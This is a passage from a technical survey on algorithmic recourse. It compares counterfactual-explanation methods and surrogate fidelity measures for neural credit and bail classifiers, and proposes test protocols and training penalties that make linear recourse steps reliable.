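The integer program respects features that must not change, but the CARLA library's version of Wachter's method cannot. On the Adult network, Wachter's method changed an average of 0.83 protected features (age, sex or race) per person, compared with 0.14 for the integer program with LIME. A method that can change someone's age has more ways to reach the boundary, which may explain part of the higher success rate of Wachter's method in the PROBE tests.

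The same problem seems to affect RecourseBench. Ahmed and colleagues treat age group, race and sex as fixed on COMPAS, so only four of the seven features can change. Yet with the linear model, PROBE and ROAR changed all seven on average. On Adult they changed all 51 encoded features, including age, sex and every indicator for a category such as marital status, which no applicant could do. CVAS changed exactly one feature per person on every dataset, so it was solving a much harder problem than the methods that changed every feature.

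### Three methods on the same networks

Ross and colleagues applied three ways of computing recourse to the same networks, which had three hidden layers of 100 tanh units. The first passes a LIME surrogate to the integer program, the second solves a linear program once using the gradient of the loss at the input, and the third is gradient descent. The study compared ordinary networks with networks trained to make the one-step linear program succeed.

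| Data | Training | LIME and integer program | One-step gradient program | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.220 | 0.007 | 0.210 |
| Adult | Special | 0.053 | 0.498 | 0.496 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.156 | 0.000 | 0.579 |
| COMPAS | Special | 0.068 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| Bail | Ordinary | 0.102 | 0.000 | 0.317 |
| Bail | Special | 0.029 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| German credit | Ordinary | 0.204 | 0.127 | 0.804 |
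| German credit | Special | 0.086 | 0.968 | 0.864 |

Ross and colleagues attribute LIME's low figures to poor approximations, and suggest that the special training made the approximations worse by making the networks less linear. But on these networks, the gradient at the input usually led to a change that worked, so LIME failed because it found a bad linear surrogate when a useful one was available. This is weak evidence about ordinary networks, because the special training had optimised the same step that the gradient program takes.

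Some of the LIME figures are also based on very few people. The overall approval rates in the paper imply that the specially trained COMPAS and bail networks refused only about 2% of applicants, or roughly ten of the 500 in each test set. A success rate of 0.068 therefore corresponds to less than one person per test. On Adult, the networks refused about 350 of 500, so the fall from 0.220 to 0.053 is much better supported.

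#### What the one-step program measures

On ordinary networks, the one-step program succeeded for between 0% and 13% of refused people. This is weaker evidence against linearisation than it looks, because the program takes only the direction from the gradient and moves every actionable feature to its limit, normally 0.75 standard deviations. Its failures show that the limit was too tight or the direction was wrong, but they don't measure errors in the estimated distance.

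The COMPAS result is the strangest. The one-step program succeeded for nobody, while gradient descent succeeded for 58% of people and LIME for 16%. Only the number of prior crimes could change, so the gradient was needed only to choose whether to raise or lower it. If the network's score rises steadily as that number falls, the best permitted point is the end of the interval, and no method restricted to the interval can succeed where the program fails.

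There are two likely explanations. The network's score may often rise and then fall within the interval, so the gradient pointed the wrong way or the step jumped over an approved range. Alternatively, gradient descent and the integer program may have been allowed to move further than 0.75 standard deviations.

The paper doesn't settle which explanation is right. Its formula restricts gradient descent to the same changes as the one-step program, but Ross and colleagues ran an existing implementation and don't say how they enforced the limits. They plot the success of gradient descent on Adult against the size of the limit, but this doesn't help much because the special training also uses the limit, so changing it produces a different network. They report no limits for the integer program.

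Gradient descent is not a reliable upper bound either, because it can miss counterfactuals that a single step finds. On the specially trained German network, the one-step program succeeded for 97% of people and gradient descent for 86%.

### Why the same method succeeds in one study and fails in another

Three of the studies tested overlapping methods on networks trained on data with the same names, and their success rates disagree widely:

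| Method | Data | CARLA tests | PROBE tests | RecourseBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Adult | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Wachter | Credit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| PROBE | Adult | – | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| PROBE | COMPAS | – | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| PROBE | Credit | – | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ROAR | Adult | – | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| ROAR | COMPAS | – | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| ROAR | Credit | – | 0.06 | 1.00 |

PROBE's much lower figures in RecourseBench are probably not due to a faulty implementation. Ahmed and colleagues used the original code and data to reproduce 26 of 36 published PROBE results to within 15%, although the recourse costs on neural networks differed noticeably.

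The networks and the data are more likely causes. The PROBE tests treated all variables as continuous and used a single hidden layer, while RecourseBench gave every category its own 0/1 feature and used two layers. The prediction tasks also differed on COMPAS, where the networks in the PROBE tests predicted whether a defendant counted as high risk (85% accuracy) and the network in RecourseBench predicted actual reoffending (69% accuracy).

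On Credit, the accuracies were 93% and 71%. About 93% of people in the full dataset don't default, so a model that approved everyone would also reach 93%. RecourseBench probably used a more balanced sample, which would change both the network's boundary and which people it refuses.

Tuning may also matter. In the PROBE tests, Pawelczyk and colleagues tried several weights for the distance penalty in each method that had one, whereas RecourseBench ran each method with fixed settings. This could explain why Wachter's method succeeded for everyone on Adult in the PROBE tests but for fewer than half in RecourseBench. In the CARLA tests, where its success rate was 0.50, Wachter's method took 16 seconds per person on the network and 0.03 seconds on logistic regression, which again suggests that many searches ran until they hit a limit.

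#### Disputed blame on local linearity

Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested ROAR and a method by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that protects recourse against noise. Both succeeded for nearly everyone on logistic regression. On the three networks, ROAR succeeded for 94%, 97% and 6% of people, and the other method for only 2% to 6%. Pawelczyk and colleagues say the cause is probably the local linear approximation that both methods use.

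This is plausible for ROAR, which normally relies on LIME surrogates when the model is a network. It fits the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues less well, because they use their linear rule only for linear classifiers. For networks, they search with the network's actual gradients and return a change only if the network still gives the favourable outcome at the worst point they found.

The 2% to 6% may therefore come from running the linear rule on a surrogate, or from searches that stopped before finding anything. Pawelczyk and colleagues don't say which version they ran.

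PROBE also uses a first-order approximation, but only over the length of the noise, and it succeeded for at least 99% of people in the same tests. The distance over which a method applies its linear approximation matters more than whether it uses one.

ROAR's high success rates on Adult and COMPAS are also misleading. Its average total change on the Adult network was 19.8, compared with 3.56 on logistic regression. The CARLA version of Adult has 20 input features, each scaled between 0 and 1, so the average counterfactual moves nearly every feature from one end of its range to the other. A method that changes the inputs this much can reach the desired class even with a very poor surrogate.

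### An experiment that would isolate the approximation error

A decisive test would change only the function given to the solver, and keep the network, the refused people, the permitted changes, the cost function and the target logit fixed. It would run the same solver on four functions: the linear approximation from the gradient at the input, a LIME fit to the logit, a surrogate built at the decision boundary, and the network itself, encoded as a mixed-integer program.

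The exact program would find the counterfactual that requires the smallest change for each person, or prove that none exists within the limits. The evaluation could then exclude people without recourse, so that overly tight limits don't count as failures of the methods. The same procedure on logistic regression would serve as a control, because the gradient there is exact. A success rate below 100% among people who have recourse would therefore reveal a fault in the solver or the limits.

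When a surrogate's advice fails, a search along the advised direction on the real network would show whether the distance or the direction was wrong. If the network's output becomes an approval further along, within the limits, the error was in the distance. Otherwise it was in the direction. The failed L2 advice in the two-feature example from earlier sections would count as a distance error, because continuing in the same direction eventually leads to approval. Comparing the repaired advice with the exact optimum would also show how much larger the advised change is than necessary.

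The test should cover several trained networks per dataset, since LARR's complete failure on COMPAS may be specific to one network. It should also include more people, because at a validity of 0.9 the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 50 people and 1.3 with 500.

None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions. Ross and colleagues come closest to comparing surrogates on the same networks, but the limits on the changes may have differed. Yueksel's experiments, described earlier, measure the error in distance more cleanly because they compare a single gradient step with the distance the real network requires in the same direction. But they don't include limits on what people can change, and they don't compare the gradient with LIME under the same solver.

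The tools for the full experiment already exist. The exact search by Mohammadi and colleagues works on networks with two layers of 10 neurons, and the integer program can take any of the linear surrogates as input. These networks are smaller than those in RecourseBench, so the results might not carry over to larger ones.

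## Testing whether a surrogate gives the right counterfactual

A surrogate usually comes with a fidelity score, which measures how closely its outputs match the network's over a set of samples a₁, a₂, … near the input. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares the errors f(aᵢ) − g(aᵢ), averages them and takes the square root. R² compares the errors with the network's own variation over the samples:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(aᵢ) − g(aᵢ))² / Σ(f(aᵢ) − f̄)²,

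where f̄ is the network's average output. A perfect fit has an R² of 1, and always predicting f̄ gives 0. Adjusted R² subtracts a little for each extra term in the surrogate.

A surrogate can have a high R² and a low RMSE and still give the wrong counterfactual. The applicant on £30,000 has a score of −1.2, which rises by 0.08 per £1,000 up to £40,000 and by 0.02 per £1,000 after that, so she needs £60,000 to reach the boundary at 0. A line fitted to incomes between £20,000 and £40,000 has an R² of 1 and an RMSE of 0, but it reaches 0 at £45,000. A line fitted to incomes spread evenly from £0 to £60,000 is still wrong, even though the samples extend to the boundary. It has an R² of 0.96 and an RMSE of 0.22, but it reaches 0 at £51,700, where her true score is −0.17 and the bank refuses her.

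The counterfactual's accuracy depends on the line's error at the true boundary, not on its average error. At £60,000 the network's score is 0 but the line's value is 0.53, more than twice the RMSE. The line's slope is 0.064 per £1,000, so it puts the boundary about £8,300 too close (0.53 / 0.064). If the line were flatter, the same error in the score would produce a larger error in the boundary.

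### Does a lower average error help?

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, lower the RMSE with HF-LIME, which changes LIME in two ways. It samples from a ball around the input instead of sampling widely and reweighting. It also replaces the linear regression with a sum of hinges, functions of the form max(0, xⱼ − t) and max(0, t − xⱼ), and fits the kinks t to the data.

The tests of HF-LIME covered five datasets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths. On average, its RMSE was 65% below LIME's and 32% below that of LEMON, which uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate. LEMON's RMSE was already 47% below LIME's, so most of the improvement came from better sampling and didn't require a nonlinear surrogate. In a few settings, HF-LIME had a higher RMSE than LEMON. For a neural network on breast cancer data at LIME's default width, its RMSE was 0.287, against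 0.228 for LEMON.

Shrestha and colleagues report only the RMSE of the predicted probabilities, so they don't show that HF-LIME's lower error leads to better counterfactuals. Their smallest errors come from the narrowest kernels. For a network on diabetes data, HF-LIME's RMSE was 0.001 at a width of 0.1, but at that width every sample lies within about half a unit of the input, so a boundary further away has no influence on the fit. At the default width, HF-LIME's RMSE for a network on credit data was 0.308, which is large for a probability. LIME's was 0.650, which is worse than predicting 0.5 for every input, because that can never give an RMSE above 0.5.

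Hinges could still help our applicant. If the samples extend beyond £40,000, the method can place a kink there and fit

−0.4 + 0.02·max(0, x − 40) − 0.08·max(0, 40 − x),

with income x in thousands of pounds. Setting this to 0 gives the right answer, £60,000. But the bank would have to solve the fitted function itself, because HF-LIME reports a single number per feature, which it gets by aggregating the coefficients of that feature's hinges. If aggregating means adding, income gets 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06, which wrongly suggests that earning more would hurt her. Solving the function is also harder than solving a linear surrogate. Each hinge is a ReLU unit, so the surrogate is itself a small ReLU network, and the search may no longer be convex.

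### Accuracy at the input and at the boundary

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) show that a surrogate can be accurate on average but wrong where the user relies on it. They use features that are −1 or 1 and a surrogate w·z, and they distinguish two errors. The fidelity error is the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over random inputs z near x. The relevance error is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over only those with w·z = w·x, to which the surrogate gives the same score as x. For a network that outputs −1 or 1, the relevance error is the probability that such an input gets a different decision from x. For example, if a surrogate explains a bank's approval by low debts and a long credit history, its relevance error is the chance that the bank refuses someone with the same weighted total of those two features.

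They trained networks on 16 benchmarks, eight for classification and eight for regression, and explained ten inputs from each using surrogates with five non-zero weights. One of their methods finds the weights with a mixed-integer program and requires the surrogate to reproduce the network's output at x. They call this constraint anchoring, and LIME doesn't impose it. LIME had a lower fidelity error than the mixed-integer method on 14 of the 16 benchmarks, but its relevance error was higher on 15 and equal on the other. On the Nomao data, for example, LIME's fidelity error was 0.190 and the mixed-integer method's was 0.227, but LIME's relevance error was 0.405 and the mixed-integer method's was 0.225. LIME's relevance error was therefore 1.8 times as large on Nomao, while the median ratio across the benchmarks was 1.3.

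Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's lower fidelity error to the missing constraint. LIME's advantage in average fit grew with the gap between its surrogate and the network's output at x, with a correlation of 0.92. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, this gap was more than 1, on a scale where the two classes are −1 and 1. An error of that size towards the other class puts x on the wrong side of the surrogate's boundary, and a counterfactual search would then indicate that a refused applicant needs no change.

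The mixed-integer method was not always exact in practice. On the six benchmarks with the most features, the solver proved its answer optimal for only 2 of 60 inputs within the two-minute limit. The test also used only ten inputs per benchmark, and the errors varied widely between inputs.

The study doesn't cover counterfactuals, and its remedy doesn't necessarily work for them. If we shift the line fitted to incomes from £0 to £60,000 so that it passes through our applicant's true score, it reaches 0 at £48,600 instead of £51,700, which is even further from the £60,000 she needs. Relevance error concerns inputs that the surrogate scores the same as x, whereas a counterfactual is an input where the score has changed enough to reverse the decision. A surrogate for counterfactuals therefore has to be accurate at the decision boundary, and matching the network at x doesn't ensure that.

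### Measuring the error in the counterfactual itself

The counterfactual fidelity error of White and d'Avila Garcez, familiar from the first section, measures accuracy at the boundary directly, one feature at a time. Their system, CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression), uses this error both to grade surrogates and to improve them:

1. Move each feature away from its current value in regular steps until the network's decision flips, and record the change.
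2. Label 50,000 random inputs with the network and keep about 200 near x, a third of them from each of three bands of predicted probability.
3. Fit a regression that passes through x, with squares and products of features if they help.
4. Solve the regression for the change each feature would need, and compare it with the change from step 1.
5. Optionally, add the flip points from step 1 to the data with ten times the normal weight, and fit again.

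They count an estimated change as faithful if its error is below 0.25. These are the percentages of faithful estimates:

| Data | CLEAR | CLEAR with flip points | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80 | 80 | 26 |
| Iris | 80 | 99.8 | 30 |
| Diabetes | 57 | 77 | 20 |
| Credit | 39 | 55 | 12 |
| Breast cancer | 54 | 81 | 14 |

These failures were hard to detect from the usual statistics. On the credit data, LIME's surrogates had an average adjusted R² of about 0.7 and classified more than 94% of the test observations correctly, but only 12% of their estimated changes were faithful. In one run on the Adult data, CLEAR's regressions had an average adjusted R² of 0.97 and a classification accuracy of 98%, but only 59% of the estimates were faithful.

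Much of CLEAR's advantage over LIME seems to come from its samples, which span the region between x and the boundary. When White and d'Avila Garcez removed the squared and product terms, CLEAR's fidelity fell but was still much higher than LIME's.

The column with flip points makes the regression look better than it is, because CLEAR fits the regression to the same points that it uses for testing. A fairer test would leave out a feature's flip point when fitting the regression and then check the estimate for that feature.

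Because the error is an absolute difference, it also doesn't show whether the estimated change was too small or too large. In another diabetes case, the regression estimated that glucose had to fall by 0.512, but the fall needed to change the network's classification was 0.557. The error of 0.045 counts as faithful, yet a patient who followed the estimate would not have changed the classification. If the two values were swapped, the error would be the same, but the advice would work. Reporting the size of the estimated change minus the size of the needed change is better, because a negative value means the advice is invalid and a positive value means it asks for unnecessary effort.

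### Comparing the gradient with the boundary's normal

CLEAR's measure covers one feature at a time, so it can't show whether advice that changes several features combines them in the right proportions. With Euclidean distance, the shortest change points along the boundary's normal (the direction at right angles to it), which is the gradient at the nearest boundary point x′. One can compute the angle θ between that gradient and the one at x:

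cos θ = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) / (‖∇f(x)‖₂ ‖∇f(x′)‖₂).

If the boundary is flat, the path along the gradient at x is 1/cos θ times as long as the shortest change, where θ is the angle between the gradients at x and at the boundary. That is 15% longer at 30° and twice as long at 60°, and at 90° the path never reaches the boundary. In the two-feature example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.8·max(0, x₁ − 1) − 2, the gradient is (1, 0.5) at the applicant's input and (0.2, 0.5) once x₁ passes 1. The angle between them is 42° and 1/cos θ is 1.34, which explains why continuing in the direction of the L2 advice took her a third further than the optimum. If distance is measured with the L1 norm, the test is instead whether the same feature has the largest slope per unit of distance at both points. In this example, that feature changes from income at the start to time in the job beyond the kink.

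*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) gives a condition under which the two gradients agree, which amounts to a curvature bound like the one used earlier for smooth networks. If the curvature is at most M out to the nearest boundary point, at distance d, the gradients at x and x′ differ by at most Md. If Md is also smaller than G, the length of the gradient at x, then sin θ is at most Md/G. For example, with G = 2, M = 0.5 and d = 1, the angle is at most about 14°, and following the gradient to a flat boundary adds at most about 3% to the shortest distance.

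In their experiments, Wang and colleagues measured the length of the difference between the two gradients, not the angle between them. On 5,000 small photographs, this length averaged 59.9 for an ordinary network and 1.23 for one trained to withstand attacks. These figures don't show how much better the directions agree, because multiplying a network's outputs by ten makes the difference ten times as long without changing the angle. They also took the gradient of a single class's logit, not of the difference between two logits. Their x′ was the closest point that several attacks found, and a closer one may exist.

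A bank that has already found a boundary point by repeating the linearisation can compute the angle with one more gradient. The angle describes only the boundary near that point, so a small angle doesn't rule out a closer part of the boundary in another direction.

### Checking the direction against attributions

Many explanation tools report attributions, one number per feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, a bank can't use complete and linear attributions to check whether its advice moves each feature the right way. Completeness means that the attributions add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a baseline, which may be the training data or a single reference input. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that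 feature's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory.

The theorem concerns how the model behaves when one feature varies within a chosen distance of its current value. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously over a wider range than this, and part of the baseline lies in that wider range but outside the chosen distance.
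- The possible models include ones with either of the two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, continued outside the chosen distance by simple piecewise-linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The theorem implies a limit on any rule for choosing, from the attributions alone, whether to raise or lower a feature. The rule's worst-case probability of being right when raising is correct, plus its worst-case probability of being right when lowering is correct, is at most 1, which is also the total for a coin toss.

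Two models that score applicants by income show how this happens. Both give a score of −2.2 at the baseline income of £0 and −1.2 at £30,000. In the first, the score rises steadily with income. In the second, it rises to −1.0 at £20,000 and then falls by 0.02 per £1,000. By completeness, income gets an attribution of 1 in both models, but an applicant on £30,000 who earned more would raise her score in the first and lower it in the second. The general proof works the same way, adjusting the model far from x to give the attribution any chosen value.

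The theorem describes the worst case over every model in the class, so results on trained networks could be better. Bilodeau and colleagues give some evidence that they aren't. On networks trained on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at finding the right direction. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

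The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient can reliably distinguish a feature that affects the output from one that barely does, but a counterfactual usually needs a larger change. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it.

### Why stable advice isn't necessarily correct

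A method can give useful advice and still fail a test that changes the applicant's features slightly and checks whether the advice stays nearly the same. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, any method that gives useful advice to everyone must fail this test.

If a person can move at most a distance r, a method is recourse sensitive when its advice always points towards some permitted input within that distance that gives her what she wants. The length of the advice doesn't matter, and any advice is acceptable for someone with no such input within reach. A method is robust if its advice changes continuously with the input x.

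For every r, there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and robust. The theorem's assumptions are mild. Whether a change satisfies the person must depend only on the model's outputs before and after it, and there must be one output that leaves her dissatisfied and another that would satisfy her. The input space must also contain a line segment longer than r along which people can move. The result holds whether people can change every feature, change only a limited number, or move only in certain directions. It also covers counterfactuals, because the change δ is itself a list with one number per feature.

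The two-unit network from the first section, which approves inputs up to −1/3 and from 1 upwards, shows the conflict. Suppose people can move at most 0.7. Refused people below 0.3 can reach only the approved inputs on the left, and those above 0.367 can reach only those on the right, so the advice must be negative for the first group and positive for the second. If the advice changes continuously, it must pass through 0 in between, and someone who could reach either side is told to do nothing. The nearest counterfactual avoids this by jumping at x = 1/3 from a decrease of 2/3 to an increase of 2/3. A large difference between the advice for two similar applicants is therefore not evidence of an approximation error.

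The theorem doesn't establish how many people are affected, and it may be very few. SmoothGrad's averaged gradient changes continuously. In this network, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, it points the right way for everyone except a person at 0.337, where it is zero. The size of the recommended change is a bigger problem. For someone at 0.33, the averaged slope is so small that the linear step is a decrease of about 36, when a decrease of 0.66 is enough. Recourse sensitivity doesn't depend on the size of the change, so this still counts as good advice.

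Fokkema and colleagues suggest offering people several options. In this example, that would mean telling people near the middle about both −1/3 and 1. The conflict also disappears for some restricted classes of model, including linear models.

### A test protocol

A bank can run its own network as often as it likes, so it can check its advice directly. Four checks cover the three harms that approximation error can cause:

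1. **Run the network at x + δ.** This detects invalid counterfactuals. The bank should also count the applicants for whom the method returned nothing.
2. **Compare the predicted score with the actual one.** An actual score below the prediction means that the surrogate was too optimistic, even if a safety margin kept the advice valid. An actual score well above it suggests that the change is larger than necessary.
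3. **Search back along the path from x + δ to x.** This detects excess size that comes from going too far. Testing about 50 evenly spaced points, then bisecting just before the first approved one, makes it less likely that the search misses an earlier crossing. If the advice was invalid, the bank can search forwards instead. Any new point must respect the limits on the applicant's changes.
4. **For a sample of applicants, solve the problem again with an exact or strong iterative solver.** This detects changes to the wrong features, and the excess cost that comes from moving in the wrong direction. Both methods must use the same norm and the same limits.

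Three small networks from earlier sections show what each check contributes. The linear L2 advice has a predicted score of 0 in each case.

| Network | Advice and cost | Actual score | Cheapest approved point on the path | True optimum and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income counts for less above x₁ = 1 | (1.6, 0.8), 1.79 | −0.48 | none | (1, 2), 2.24 |
| Income counts for more above x₁ = 1 | (1.6, 0.8), 1.79 | 0.48 | 1.53 | (1.44, 0.40), 1.50 |
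| x₂ has no effect below 0.5 | (4, 0), 4 | 0 | 4 | (0.35, 1.41), 1.46 |

Running the network shows that the advice in the first row fails. In the second row, the advice is valid, but the high score is a warning, and searching back removes nearly all the excess change. The advice in the last row passes the first three checks perfectly. Only the comparison with another solver shows that it involves a larger change than necessary and relies on the wrong feature.

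The first three checks take one run of the network plus several dozen more for the search, so the bank can run them for every applicant. The sample for the fourth should include people whose advice passed the other checks, and people far from the boundary, where large errors are most likely. If an exact solver finds no serious fault among n randomly chosen applicants, the true rate of such faults is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, finding none among sixty applicants rules out a rate above roughly 5% at that confidence level.

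An iterative solver provides weaker evidence. If it finds a smaller valid change than the surrogate's, the surrogate certainly asked for more than necessary, but a smaller change may exist even if the solver finds none. Restarting the solver from several approved examples makes the comparison stricter. If the bank uses the results to choose a kernel width or a safety margin, it should repeat all four checks on applicants whose data it didn't use to make that choice.

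## Training networks so that the linear approximation holds

The methods described so far leave the network unchanged and either improve the search for a counterfactual or check the result. A bank that trains its own network can instead train it to be closer to linear, so that a single linear step is more likely to work.

### Penalising the local linearity error

The local linearity error is the largest gap between the network and its linearisation within a distance ε of the input:

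γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |f(x + δ) − f(x) − δ·∇f(x)|.

If the bank knows γ, it can guarantee approval by raising the target score from 0 to γ, as long as the longer step still fits inside the ball. In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.8·max(0, x₁ − 1) − 2, the largest error within a radius ε of (0, 0) is zero for ε up to 1 and 0.8(ε − 1) beyond that. With a radius of 2, γ is 0.8 and the L2 step to that target has length 2.50, so it leaves the ball. With a radius of 4, γ is 2.4 and the step fits, but its length of 3.94 is a third more than the 2.98 needed in that direction. If training reduced the coefficient 0.8 to 0.2, a ball of radius 2 would be enough, and the guaranteed step would have length 1.97, compared with the 1.92 needed.

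Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, introduced a penalty on this error to defend image classifiers against attacks. For each batch of training images, their method does the following:

1. Start from a random δ inside the ball.
2. Take a few gradient steps that increase the linearity error at δ, projecting back into the ball after each.
3. Add the error at the resulting δ to the training loss, along with a smaller penalty on |δ·∇ℓ(x)|, and update the weights.

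The network uses softplus instead of ReLU units because the penalty assumes a smooth function. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, two inner steps were enough. Training took 7 hours, compared with 36 for standard adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. The network classified 47.0% of images correctly under attack, compared with 39.7% with standard adversarial training.

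The radius over which the network is trained to be nearly linear matters more for recourse than for defence, because an attack is tiny by definition, while a counterfactual has to reach the decision boundary. In these tests each pixel could change by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. When Qin and colleagues raised this limit to 16, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 72.7% to 51.2%. Loan data have far fewer features than photographs, so training for linearity over a useful distance may reduce accuracy less there, but given this result it would be unsafe to assume that the loss is small.

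Qin and colleagues penalise the linearity error of the training loss ℓ, but for recourse a bank should penalise the linearity error of the logit. The cross-entropy loss is curved even when the logit is perfectly linear, and it curves less when the logit's gradient is smaller. Qin and colleagues show that a loss with a small linearity error must be nearly flat, up to an approximation error. A flat loss helps the network resist attacks, but a flatter score means that applicants have to change their features more to be approved.

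*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the same error at a single δ instead of at the worst one. A bank could adapt this by choosing the linear recourse step as δ. The linearised score there is 0, so the error is the absolute value of the network's real score at the advised point. This variant would penalise the error that matters to applicants, but it is untested.

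### Relying less on features people cannot change

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adapt the penalty to recourse. Their Actionable Locally Linear Regularizer, ALLR, adds this to the training loss for each person:

μ₁·γ(ε, x) + μ₂·‖∇ᵤf(x)‖.

Here ∇ᵤf(x) contains only the slopes for features the person cannot change, and μ₁ and μ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The paper says the first term is always zero for logistic regression. That is true of the logit but not of the probability, so the claim presumably refers to the logit.

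The second term is included because noise can affect every feature, but the applicant can compensate only through the features she controls. In the running example with income fixed, protection against noise of 0.1 lengthened the step from 4 to 4.22. If training halved the slope for income and left the gap unchanged, the same protection would need a step of only 4.14. Setting μ₂ extremely high is effectively the same as deleting the unchangeable features, which often led to poor predictions in the paper's tests.

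The experiments used logistic regressions and neural networks trained on five datasets: COMPAS, Adult, South German credit, bail and a partly synthetic loan dataset. Recourse had to remain valid under noise of 0.1 standard deviations. Compared with ordinary training, ALLR increased the share of people who had such recourse by up to 100%, and the recourse generally required similar or smaller changes. Accuracy fell by up to 3% and didn't fall at all on three of the five datasets.

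These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a single linear step became more reliable, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found recourse for networks with an iterative search that recomputes the gradient. ALLR also helped logistic regression, where there is no linearity error to remove, so the whole gain there must come from the second term. On networks, removing either term made robust recourse harder to find, which is the best evidence that the linearity penalty helps. The researchers chose the penalty strengths that made robust recourse easiest to find while keeping predictions acceptable, so a bank with different data may see smaller gains.

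### Training for a one-step answer

Ross and colleagues pursue a different goal. They don't ask the network to be linear, only that the answer to a linearised problem should work. Their training loop has these steps:

1. Take a training example and compute the gradient of the loss that the network would have if the correct label were "approve".
2. Solve a linear program for the permitted change δ that most reduces this loss according to the gradient.
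3. Run the real network at x + δ and compute the loss there, again with "approve" as the label.
4. Update the weights to reduce the ordinary loss plus λ times the loss from step 3.

(The paper prints the update with a plus sign, which would increase both losses.) This loop finds the change that most helps the applicant and trains the network to give a favorable decision after that change, whereas ordinary adversarial training makes the network robust to the change that most harms its performance.

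As reported earlier, this training made one-step answers succeed far more often but advice from LIME surrogates less often, and Ross and colleagues suggest that it makes the network more nonlinear. They didn't measure nonlinearity, but it is easy to see how both results could occur together. Their program moves each feature to its limit, so it uses only the sign of each slope, and the training rewards a high score at the end of the step without constraining the path. For example, suppose income is the only feature, it can rise by at most 0.75, and

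f(x) = 0.1x + 40·max(0, x − 0.7) − 1.

The one-step answer from 0 is 0.75, where the score is 1.08, so the training has succeeded. But the linearisation puts the boundary at 10 instead of 0.72.

In Qin and colleagues' image networks, adversarial training against one- or two-step attacks left a linearity error of around 10, compared with around 0.1 for four or more steps. These measurements do not clearly support the suggestion, because misleading gradients lower the loss in adversarial training by making the attack fail. Ross's training lowers the loss when the one-step search succeeds, so it does not reward misleading gradients. Measuring γ before and after Ross's training would settle whether the suggestion is right.

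The accuracy results are worse than the paper's statement that recourse improves "without sacrificing performance".

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Ross's training |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.0% | 78.7% |
| COMPAS | 66.7% | 56.5% |
| Bail | 64.3% | 62.9% |
| German credit | 60.0% | 52.7% |

Ross and colleagues chose each decision threshold to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The F1 score fell by less than accuracy did on COMPAS and German credit, but by slightly more on Adult and bail. But the precision and recall figures for COMPAS imply that approving everyone would have been right about 56% of the time, and the trained network was barely more accurate than that.

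They can also guarantee recourse by lowering the approval threshold. They use held-out data to choose a threshold at which, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of people are either approved immediately or could be approved after a one-step change. Approving everyone would also meet this condition, so the guarantee is useful only if the predictions remain accurate. On the Adult dataset, adding the guarantee reduced their network's F1 score from 0.64 to 0.53.

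Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that a network trained to respond strongly to small changes is fragile. In their comparison, Ross's training gave recourse that required very small changes, but ALLR generally gave more people recourse that still worked under noise. Ross and colleagues found a milder effect in their own tests. After they added random noise to the advised changes, 84% to 87% still worked on the Adult dataset, compared with 100% under ordinary training, and the COMPAS and bail datasets showed little or no loss.

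### Low-curvature networks

Training can also reduce curvature directly. Raw curvature is a poor target, because dividing every score by ten also divides the curvature by ten without moving the boundary. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the curvature by the length of the gradient. Call this normalised curvature C, and let d be the length of the linear step. For a score with constant normalising gradient G at x and curvature at most CG along the way, the error at the end of the step is at most Cd/2 of the gap the applicant has to close. The guarantee from the earlier curvature bounds requires Cd to be at most 1/2. (The corresponding inequality in the paper contains the length of the step where it should contain its square.)

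Their method controls each layer separately. Linear layers have no curvature, so they only fix how much these layers can stretch their inputs. For the hidden units they use a shifted softplus,

ln((1 + e^(βz))/2)/β,

which approaches max(0, z) for large β and the straight line z/2 as β goes to 0. The network learns β during training, and a penalty pushes it down. They compared this with other methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs:

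| Training | Accuracy | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4% | 19.7 | 271 | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 77.4% | 18.1 | 70 | 100 |
| Low-curvature | 77.3% | 22.0 | 70 | 160 |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 77.3% | 9.9 | 25 | 350 |
| CURE | 76.5% | 8.9 | 116 | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 77.0% | 8.0 | 64 | 500 |

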